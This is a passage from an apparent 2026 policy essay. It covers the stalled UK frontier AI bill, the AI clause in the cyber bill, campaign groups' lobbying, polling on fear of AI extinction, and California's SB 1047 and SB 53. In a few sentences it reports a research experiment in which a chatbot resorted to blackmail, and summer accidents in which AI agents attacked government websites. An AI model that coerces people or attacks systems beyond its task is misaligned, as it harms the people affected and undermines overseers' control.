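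Narayan was unconvinced, and said at Labour's party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is much less restrictive than a ban. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

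That case points to a bigger problem with Narayan's argument. The companies that Labour had promised to regulate mostly train their models abroad and sell them in Britain. A law that stops them from training in Britain does nothing about the models that British hospitals and power companies use.

On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced new security measures. Two pilot schemes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government software across 18 departments, and he was urgently extending this work. Officials would plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, and explore how British hardware expertise could help verify developers' claims about their systems. A taskforce under Patrick Vallance, reporting to Burnham, would lead the wider work. These are sensible precautions, but none puts a duty on developers. The Cabinet Office's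 *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) includes Narayan's message to companies that cannot control a system's risks, "do not release the system", but companies remained free to ignore it.

### The clause in the cyber bill

Narayan also said the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The bill updates the rules for providers of essential services, such as energy, health care and drinking water, and for the technology firms they depend on. Narayan wanted the bill to deal better with AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, perhaps through reports of near misses.

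A week later the government tabled a clause that, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, would help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Industry consultation and secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under an act) would come later.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers. On her reading, the government would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse. A developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if a customer such as an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith is a critic of the clause, but her account of how far the powers could stretch is compatible with ministers' account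 of what they wanted them for. Which account was closer would depend on the later regulations.

If Smith is right about how the clause works, it would cover companies because of who was using their models, whereas Labour's 2024 promise covered them because of what they were building. The clause would presumably not cover a developer whose model no essential service relied on, or a model that a company was still testing or using only for its own research. It is therefore a poor substitute for testing before release, although it may give officials better information after an accident.

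Smith also objected to the procedure, because the government had added the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. American safety groups have often wanted to attach a modest measure to a bill that will pass anyway, as the British government was doing here. This is an effective way to make law, but it leaves the measure with few public defenders if a later government wants to repeal it.

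She also objected that regulation was already reducing Britain's access to AI. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain relative to the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so going without one had not prevented delays.

The clause was still not law in early December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. The bill's main reporting duties would require regulated organisations to give notice of an incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. These duties would apply to service providers and data centres, and to an AI company only if it also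 came under the bill.

### *Guardrails for growth*

While the clause was going through Parliament, a Commons committee was working out what a fuller law would need. Its inquiry began on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how members then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee published its report on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour MPs, including the chair, Liam Byrne.

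The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and made recommendations on each. It wanted the government to explain how several measures would fit together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The bill Labour promised in 2024 was far narrower, with one main duty. The table compares the committee's main proposals with existing law.

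| Power or duty | Who has proposed it | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must give the government access to models | Labour in 2024; the committee | Not law; access is voluntary |
| Officials may inspect and test AI that essential services rely on | The government, in the cyber bill clause | Before Parliament; would also need detailed regulations |
| Developers must report serious incidents | The committee; Burnham, as a principle | Not law; the cyber bill might cover some cases |
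| Independent experts check developers' safety claims | The committee; Burnham, as a principle | Not law |
| Controls on training and on models used inside the company | The committee | Not law |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | The committee; some peers | Not law |
| A general duty on developers to prevent harm | The committee | Not law |

Burnham set out his principles on 30 November, when he answered questions from senior MPs. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The prime minister wanted humans to be able to intervene at every level, developers to report incidents rapidly, and independent experts to check their work, perhaps from inside the companies. His fourth principle was to get as much good out of AI as possible. Byrne was pleased and pointed out that much of this echoed his committee's report.

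Burnham offered the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", which he hoped to continue when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027. An international agreement would do more than a British law, because the leading developers are in the United States and China. But his government would be asking other countries to accept principles it had not yet made binding at home.

### ControlAI's briefings

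The campaign group ControlAI, whose backers include Jaan Tallinn, had been trying since late 2024 to hold Labour to its promise through private lobbying and public campaigning. Staff wrote to MPs and peers, often without an introduction, and told them in private meetings that AI could cause human extinction. They then asked the politicians to sign a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI listed the signatories on its website and gave the public a tool for writing to their representatives.

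Sixteen lawmakers had signed by February 2025. By May the group had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, many of whom knew little about AI. By December 2025 it had more than 100 signatories from several parties, including former defence secretary Des Browne and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The number of briefings later passed 140.

These results are easier to check than those of the Center for AI Policy, which held 406 meetings in Congress but would not name the offices that had accepted its edits. They are also some of the best evidence against the fear that frank talk about extinction puts politicians off. (The politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open-minded than average, and nobody knows how many ignored the email.)

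The signatures did not produce a bill. Five months after ControlAI passed 100, ministers left frontier AI out of the King's Speech. Backbenchers risk very little by signing. The British government also controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so a hundred sympathetic members can't force it to introduce a bill, though they can make it easier for others to ask for one. By the autumn of 2026, peers and two committees were demanding binding rules, some of them stricter than Labour's original plan. ControlAI's briefings may have made members more receptive to such rules, but there is no evidence that they led to the committee's report or the government's clause, and the summer's accidents would have alarmed members anyway.

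### Why the bill never came

Of the explanations for the delay in early 2025, American pressure has the most direct evidence, and Britain's dependence on American companies has become more obvious since. In an exchange published by UK Parliament, a committee chair reminded Narayan that the United States had recently delayed British access to advanced models. Narayan thought Britain should look for leverage in parts of the AI supply chain rather than try to build all of it at home. But the bill had first slipped before Trump took office. Fear of Washington made ministers cautious, but once they wanted to act, they tabled the clause, which could reach American developers, within weeks of that dispute over access.

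The government's growth policy may also help explain the delay. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the government's approach to AI had focused on the benefits for growth, although it had also taken steps on national security. This focus on growth is hard to separate from American pressure, because much of the growth that ministers hoped for depended on American investment. It also doesn't explain why they avoided such a small measure, since the companies had already said they would let the institute test their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, but argued that Britain would get the full benefit only if people trusted the technology.

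Copyright explains the bill's delay in the year after June 2025, and ministers gave it as a reason at the time. They could have left copyright out of the AI bill, but peers had just shown that they would attach it to any suitable bill, and a bill on AI would have been an obvious target. The government's definition of AI safety, which covers almost any complaint about AI, also made it harder to keep the bill short. Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety* that the government has defined the term as preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate.

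Each of these gave ministers a reason to wait, and waiting did them little political harm. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 87 percent of Britons supported making developers prove that their systems were safe before release, but there is no sign that the broken promise lost Labour any votes. Although the musicians who fought over copyright had less support in government than the safety groups did, they were famous, angry and hard to ignore, and their issue came to dominate the bill.

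Delay became awkward for the government only in the autumn of 2026, when resignations from AI companies and reports of accidents in which AI agents attacked government websites filled the news. About three weeks after refusing to legislate for its own sake, Narayan tabled a clause. Even then, the government amended its cyber bill instead of introducing the frontier AI bill it had promised.

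## Did the lack of public campaigning let attention fade?

Labour could postpone its frontier AI bill for more than two years because few British voters noticed. Some critics blame the safety groups for that kind of inattention. They say attention to catastrophic risk fell in 2024, and would have fallen less if the groups had campaigned in public instead of spending the year in meetings. Polls and press counts can show whether attention fell. Whether campaigning would have sustained it is harder to test, because no one can observe what would have happened.

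### What fell in 2024 and what did not

The best evidence of a fall in attention comes from a question the polling company YouGov first asked Americans in April 2023, about how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth." Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks the broader question of whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited.

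| Share of US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April, 43% in November | 36% around 1 December | 37% in March, 43% in June | – |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

The share of people who feared extinction from AI was ten percentage points lower at the end of 2024 than in the spring of 2023, while general unease about AI hardly changed. Most of the drop came after November 2023, when YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 adults. The late 2024 survey had 1,110 respondents and a margin of error of about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The spring 2023 figure may be a little high, though, because YouGov asked the question a few weeks after the pause letter had put the idea in the news.

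Newspaper coverage of AI risk did not fade. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that the share of Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. But that count covers AI risks of every kind. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential threats in only 6.7 percent of North American news articles about AI risk and 9 percent of European ones. If the Journal followed the North American pattern, about one in 200 of its articles in 2025 would have dealt with existential threats. Neither study tracks that subject from year to year, so coverage of it could have shrunk in 2024 while coverage of AI risk as a whole grew.

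Internet searches show no lull either. According to *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike*, a forum post, Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" grew steadily, apart from an unexplained jump between 5 June and 1 August 2025. Google reports search interest as an index rather than a count, and the jump started and stopped overnight, which looks more like a quirk in the data than a change in public interest. Many people who search for "AI safety" are also presumably interested in something other than extinction risk.

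Attention to AI in Congress plausibly declined, but the decline is hard to measure. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* describes little attention to AI between Chuck Schumer's closed Senate briefings and the news of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026. The complaint was already familiar in June 2024, when Roll Call published *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. The AI Policy Network keeps a running count of members who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, which rose from a handful in early 2023 to about 40 by mid-2026. Because the count is cumulative, it can't show a decline, but its pace is informative. People who cite it say that it doubles about every five and a half months. At that rate, it would grow from five members to 40 in under a year and a half, so most of the growth must have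 come since early 2025, with little in 2024.

Not all members of Congress who take human-level AI seriously share the safety groups' worries. *What Washington Says About AGI*, which used language models to score politicians' statements, found roughly 20 such members. Some never mentioned extinction and worried only about losing a race to China.

Commentators with little else in common thought the warnings had lost influence. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* says the industry's "practical and prosperous vision" drowned them out. Techdirt's *2024*, which is hostile to the safety groups, says "AI panic" peaked that year and then fell because the alarmists had gone too far. These are impressions, but they agree with the poll. Fear of extinction fell in 2024, and journalists' and politicians' interest in it probably fell too, but attention to AI's risks in general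 did not.

### High concern, low salience

Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds and affects their votes, which is different from what they say when asked about it. Gallup measures it by asking Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, no more than 1 percent gave answers in the category for the advancement of computers and technology between March and September 2026, while 10 to 16 percent named the cost of living. Some people worried about AI may have said "jobs" instead, but the figure didn't move even during the alarm over Mythos in those months.

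A poll of 3,008 registered voters that summer shows the gap within individual respondents. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and 6 percent put AI among their top two issues, but only about 2 percent did both. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction therefore ranked at least two other issues higher, which suggests that many of them did not mean their answer the way a safety researcher would.

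Public salience is therefore unlikely to have fallen much in 2024, because it can't have been high to begin with. Low salience also explains why majorities in favour of regulation had so little effect. In late 2024 YouGov found that 68 percent of Americans wanted AI regulated more than it was. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when an issue ranks low with voters, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. This favours private briefings, but the companies give them too, and lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

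### Other reasons attention might have fallen

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", with pollution as his main example. Experts know about a problem for years while the public ignores it. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with confidence that society can fix the problem. Gradually people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Some get discouraged, some get bored, others prefer not to think about it, and a newer issue takes over. Downs thought this cycle was most likely when a problem hurts only a minority, when its causes benefit many people or a few powerful ones, and when it stops being exciting. Catastrophic risk from AI fitted all three conditions in 2024, because it had hurt nobody, chatbots were useful, and there were no dramatic events for the news to show.

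Public attention probably faded partly because people grew used to AI. The share of Americans who had used AI tools rose from 51 percent in March 2024 to 59 percent that December, and it is hard to stay frightened of a tool one uses for everyday tasks. Downs also observed that offices created during a period of public alarm tend to outlast it. If he was right, the groups that helped set up the British and American institutes in 2023 used the alarm well, regardless of how much they campaigned publicly afterwards.

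TechCrunch favoured industry messaging as the explanation, and the companies' lobbyists certainly met the legislators who were losing interest. It is less clear how lobbying in Washington would change the survey answers of people who have never met a lobbyist. Product launches and optimistic interviews could have changed them, but that effect would be hard to distinguish from novelty wearing off.

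Effective altruism's reputation also suffered. In November 2023 a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, of fraud. Two weeks later, OpenAI's board, which included two people with links to the movement, fired chief executive Sam Altman and had to take him back within five days. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley concluded that safety advocates could not be trusted with anything important. The timing fits the fall in public concern, most of which came after YouGov's November 2023 poll, taken three days after the firing. But few of YouGov's respondents can have known what effective altruism was.

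The presidential election certainly took up public attention. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans naming an economic problem as the most important one rose from 30 percent in March 2024 to 44 percent in September, then fell back to 33 percent in November. The election could explain why reporters and members of Congress had less time for AI. It doesn't explain YouGov's result, because respondents could worry about both extinction and inflation. In March 2025, four months after the vote, YouGov still found only 37 percent concerned about extinction.

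To separate these causes, a researcher would need monthly counts of stories about catastrophic risk in several countries, and polls from otherwise similar places with and without a campaign. Boredom should reduce attention everywhere. An election should reduce it in one country for a few months, and a scandal should matter most to people who follow the industry closely. If the absence of a disaster was the main cause, attention should return after an accident. Only comparing places with and without campaigns could show that campaigning would have helped, and nobody seems to have done that in 2024.

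Later polling doesn't fit most of these theories well. YouGov (2025) reported that concern about extinction was back at 43 percent by June 2025, though there had been no disaster and the large paid campaigns had not begun. But between December and June, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society had risen from 34 to 47 percent. Fear of extinction seems to have risen with a general dislike of AI that the safety groups had done little to create.

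Experiments do suggest that publicity can work. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes three online experiments in which 10,800 people saw different news headlines. Those that presented AI as a catastrophic risk made readers more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about immediate harms. Horizon's critics had expected talk of extinction to draw attention away from those harms. It is much easier to raise a reader's concern during a survey, though, than to keep it raised for a year. To keep concern at its 2023 level, the groups would have had to repeat the message constantly to people who were hearing many other things about AI.

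### SB 1047, the public fight of 2024

California came closest to a test, because safety groups fought publicly for a state bill there. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality.

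The final version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and follow it, protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would have been barred from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

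The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, and a similar number of Hollywood figures. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democrats in Congress, including Ro Khanna. Two years later, Khanna complained that the federal testing centre published too little. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, got many of them, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

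Polls by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that support for SB 1047 among Californians rose from 59 percent in July to 70 percent in late August. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against, using a question that critics called badly biased. Since the wording could change the result that much, most respondents probably knew little about the bill. The campaign had made it famous among people who follow technology but had not given many voters a settled opinion of it.

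The bill passed the state senate by 32 votes to 1 in May and the assembly by 48 to 16 in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost regardless of where people used them, and warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security". Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants far stricter rules, had made a similar complaint.

SB 1047 is mixed evidence on whether visibility keeps public attention. The bill got much more press than any federal safety bill that year, and companies that had welcomed regulation in principle had to say which regulation they would accept. But fear of extinction fell in YouGov's national polling during the same months. That decline is only weak evidence against campaigning, because a fight over one state's bill, aimed mainly at legislators and a governor, could hardly have prevented it.

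Techdirt treats the bill as a cautionary tale about backlash. Opponents said it would send developers to prison and kill open models. They also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that might sell safety services to developers, and he gave up his stake. It is difficult to blame all this on publicity. The companies had tolerated Biden's executive order, which required them to file reports, but they fought a bill that would have let a state sue them and had a real chance of passing. Mitt Romney's stricter federal bill drew far less fire that December, probably because it was clearly about to lapse. Opponents seem to have responded more to the threat of a binding law than to the publicity around it, and a quiet campaign for the same bill would have faced most of the same lobbyists in Sacramento.

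### From the veto to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of scholars to advise him on what to do instead. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Wiener put these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

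| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required; developers also had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The largest developers must publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
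| Liability | Attorney general could sue over harm | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Without the fight over the first bill, there would have been no expert group and probably no SB 53, at least not in 2025. The campaign brought the subject to Governor Newsom, who then had to explain what he would sign. But SB 53's terms came from a quieter process and were much closer to what the companies could accept. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. People who prefer inside work could argue that a transparency bill might have passed in 2024 if Wiener had started with one, but few people then expected Newsom to accept even that.

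SB 53 also shows that a very public defeat can help a later, more moderate bill. Trevor Levin had worried that extreme demands would discredit moderate ones, but in California the demanding SB 1047 failed, and SB 53 then looked reasonable by comparison. This is a single case, though, and SB 1047 was not very extreme.

### How attention came back

Some legislators were talking about superintelligence well before the events of 2026. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes a House hearing on AI and China at which Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members. Both were addressing Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who was a witness at the hearing. This modestly supports the case for inside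 work, since a lobbyist got the subject onto the record without an accident to cite or a protest outside.

Mythos had a much wider effect. In April 2026, Rep. Min's office posted an account of a congressional roundtable that moved from deepfake pornography and government data to fears of destruction. Accidents followed over the summer. By September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported proposals from both parties amid growing concern that developers might lose control of their models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose banning superintelligence.

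A week later, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon left the industry and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His posts spread quickly, and Rozen reported for Reuters that, unlike earlier warnings from company staff, they drew in lawmakers who seldom say much about AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had succeeded "when so many others didn't". Timing is presumably part of the answer, since the danger Coxon described had been in the news all summer. When several OpenAI staff resigned with similar warnings in 2024, Congress passed no legislation in response.

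This supports the view that attention depended on something happening. It doesn't show that campaigning was pointless, because how people interpret an accident depends partly on what they already know. People who had heard that AI might escape human control could recognise the summer's news as an example, while others could treat it as an ordinary hacking story. French officials who discussed Mythos with the safety campaigner Charbel-Raphaël Segerie asked him whether it was just hype.

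The biggest public movement of these years opposed data centres and had little to do with the AI safety groups' work. By 2026, it included more than 800 American community groups. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37 percent supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if the data centre added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The data centre campaigns made AI a local election issue and gave politicians a reason to distrust the industry, but they did not make voters more interested in engineered viruses or loss of control over AI.

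### Paying for an audience

By then, safety groups were also spending money to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes this as a change of strategy after a decade of courting elite institutions. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced video makers for eight weeks and required 60 percent of their output to deal with AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

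Sponsoring established channels reaches people far more quickly than building an audience. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. One of ControlAI's paid collaborations got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. Nobody knows how many of those viewers changed their minds, and SciShow's Hank Green himself said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

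Video also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot resorted to blackmail, and it flopped. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail further down in the research paper, and the video got 10 million views. A group that relies on officials' trust could not easily work that way. Louder campaigners also risk being blamed for violence. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

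Election money came in much larger amounts. Public First Action, co-founded by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Axios it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Public First's main opponent, Leading the Future.

Public First and Leading the Future spent the most against each other in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Public First supported Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law, and Leading the Future opposed him. Bores became nationally known but lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Leicht says nobody has a compelling story about what the money achieved. Public First sees its fundraising as proof that politicians who support safeguards won't have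 to stand alone. That may be true, but some politicians drew the opposite lesson. Leicht reports that congressional leaders were advising members to take no position on AI.

The videos and the election money did little to bring attention back. Concern about extinction had recovered by June 2025, before most of this spending, and interest surged in Congress after Mythos, the summer's accidents and an unpaid post by a departing researcher. The campaigns may have helped people make sense of those events, but no such effect has appeared yet in Gallup's figures.

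### Whether to build a mass movement

Leicht worries that nobody can steer a mass movement. A coalition large enough to frighten politicians has to include trade unions, child safety groups and populists of both parties, most of whom care little about frontier models. They can agree on what to block but would never trade away something they value for narrow rules on catastrophic risk. He argues that concentrated spending adds to the problem, because opponents can easily identify a small cluster of organisations with similar donors and raise money against it. He would rather have many separate groups, each able to talk to a different kind of politician, even if they sometimes fight each other. He does not want pause campaigners to disappear, and says that donors who believe in a pause should fund a campaign for one.

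The Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest, is more hopeful about public pressure. It has reviewed earlier movements and concluded that protest can shift public opinion and sometimes votes, usually by a few percentage points, which is a lot in a close contest. In March 2026, it published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults on what makes people act on AI. Participants read about different harms, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. By the end, more than a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

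How much a text motivated people depended heavily on its subject. On an index that gave the most motivating harm a score of 100, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index compares harms with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that extinction motivates almost nobody. Reading a text in a survey is also very different from joining a movement. But the ranking fits what happened in Pennsylvania and London, and it suggests that a large movement is possible as long as extinction isn't its main subject.

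That result supports Leicht's argument almost as much as the Social Change Lab's. If concerns about water, electricity bills and children bring people in, the movement will want laws about those issues. The movement's defenders can argue that a framework built for one harm can later cover others, as happened with Britain's Online Safety Act. The death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material online, made the Act urgent, but it grew to cover far more than her case. Yet the duties that safety groups want most, such as testing models before release, don't follow naturally from a campaign about power bills, so somebody would have to add them to the law.

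Both sides can find support in ARI's recent record. In 2025 it belonged to a very broad alliance that helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws, a ban that would have threatened SB 53. In 2026 it opposed a draft bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill would have applied the strongest state rules on frontier models nationwide, but ARI objected because it would also have overridden many state laws. Once the calm newcomer in Washington, ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that linked the override to school shootings and ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht notes that the advertisements left out the bill's safety rules, though he doubts that the bill would have passed anyway.
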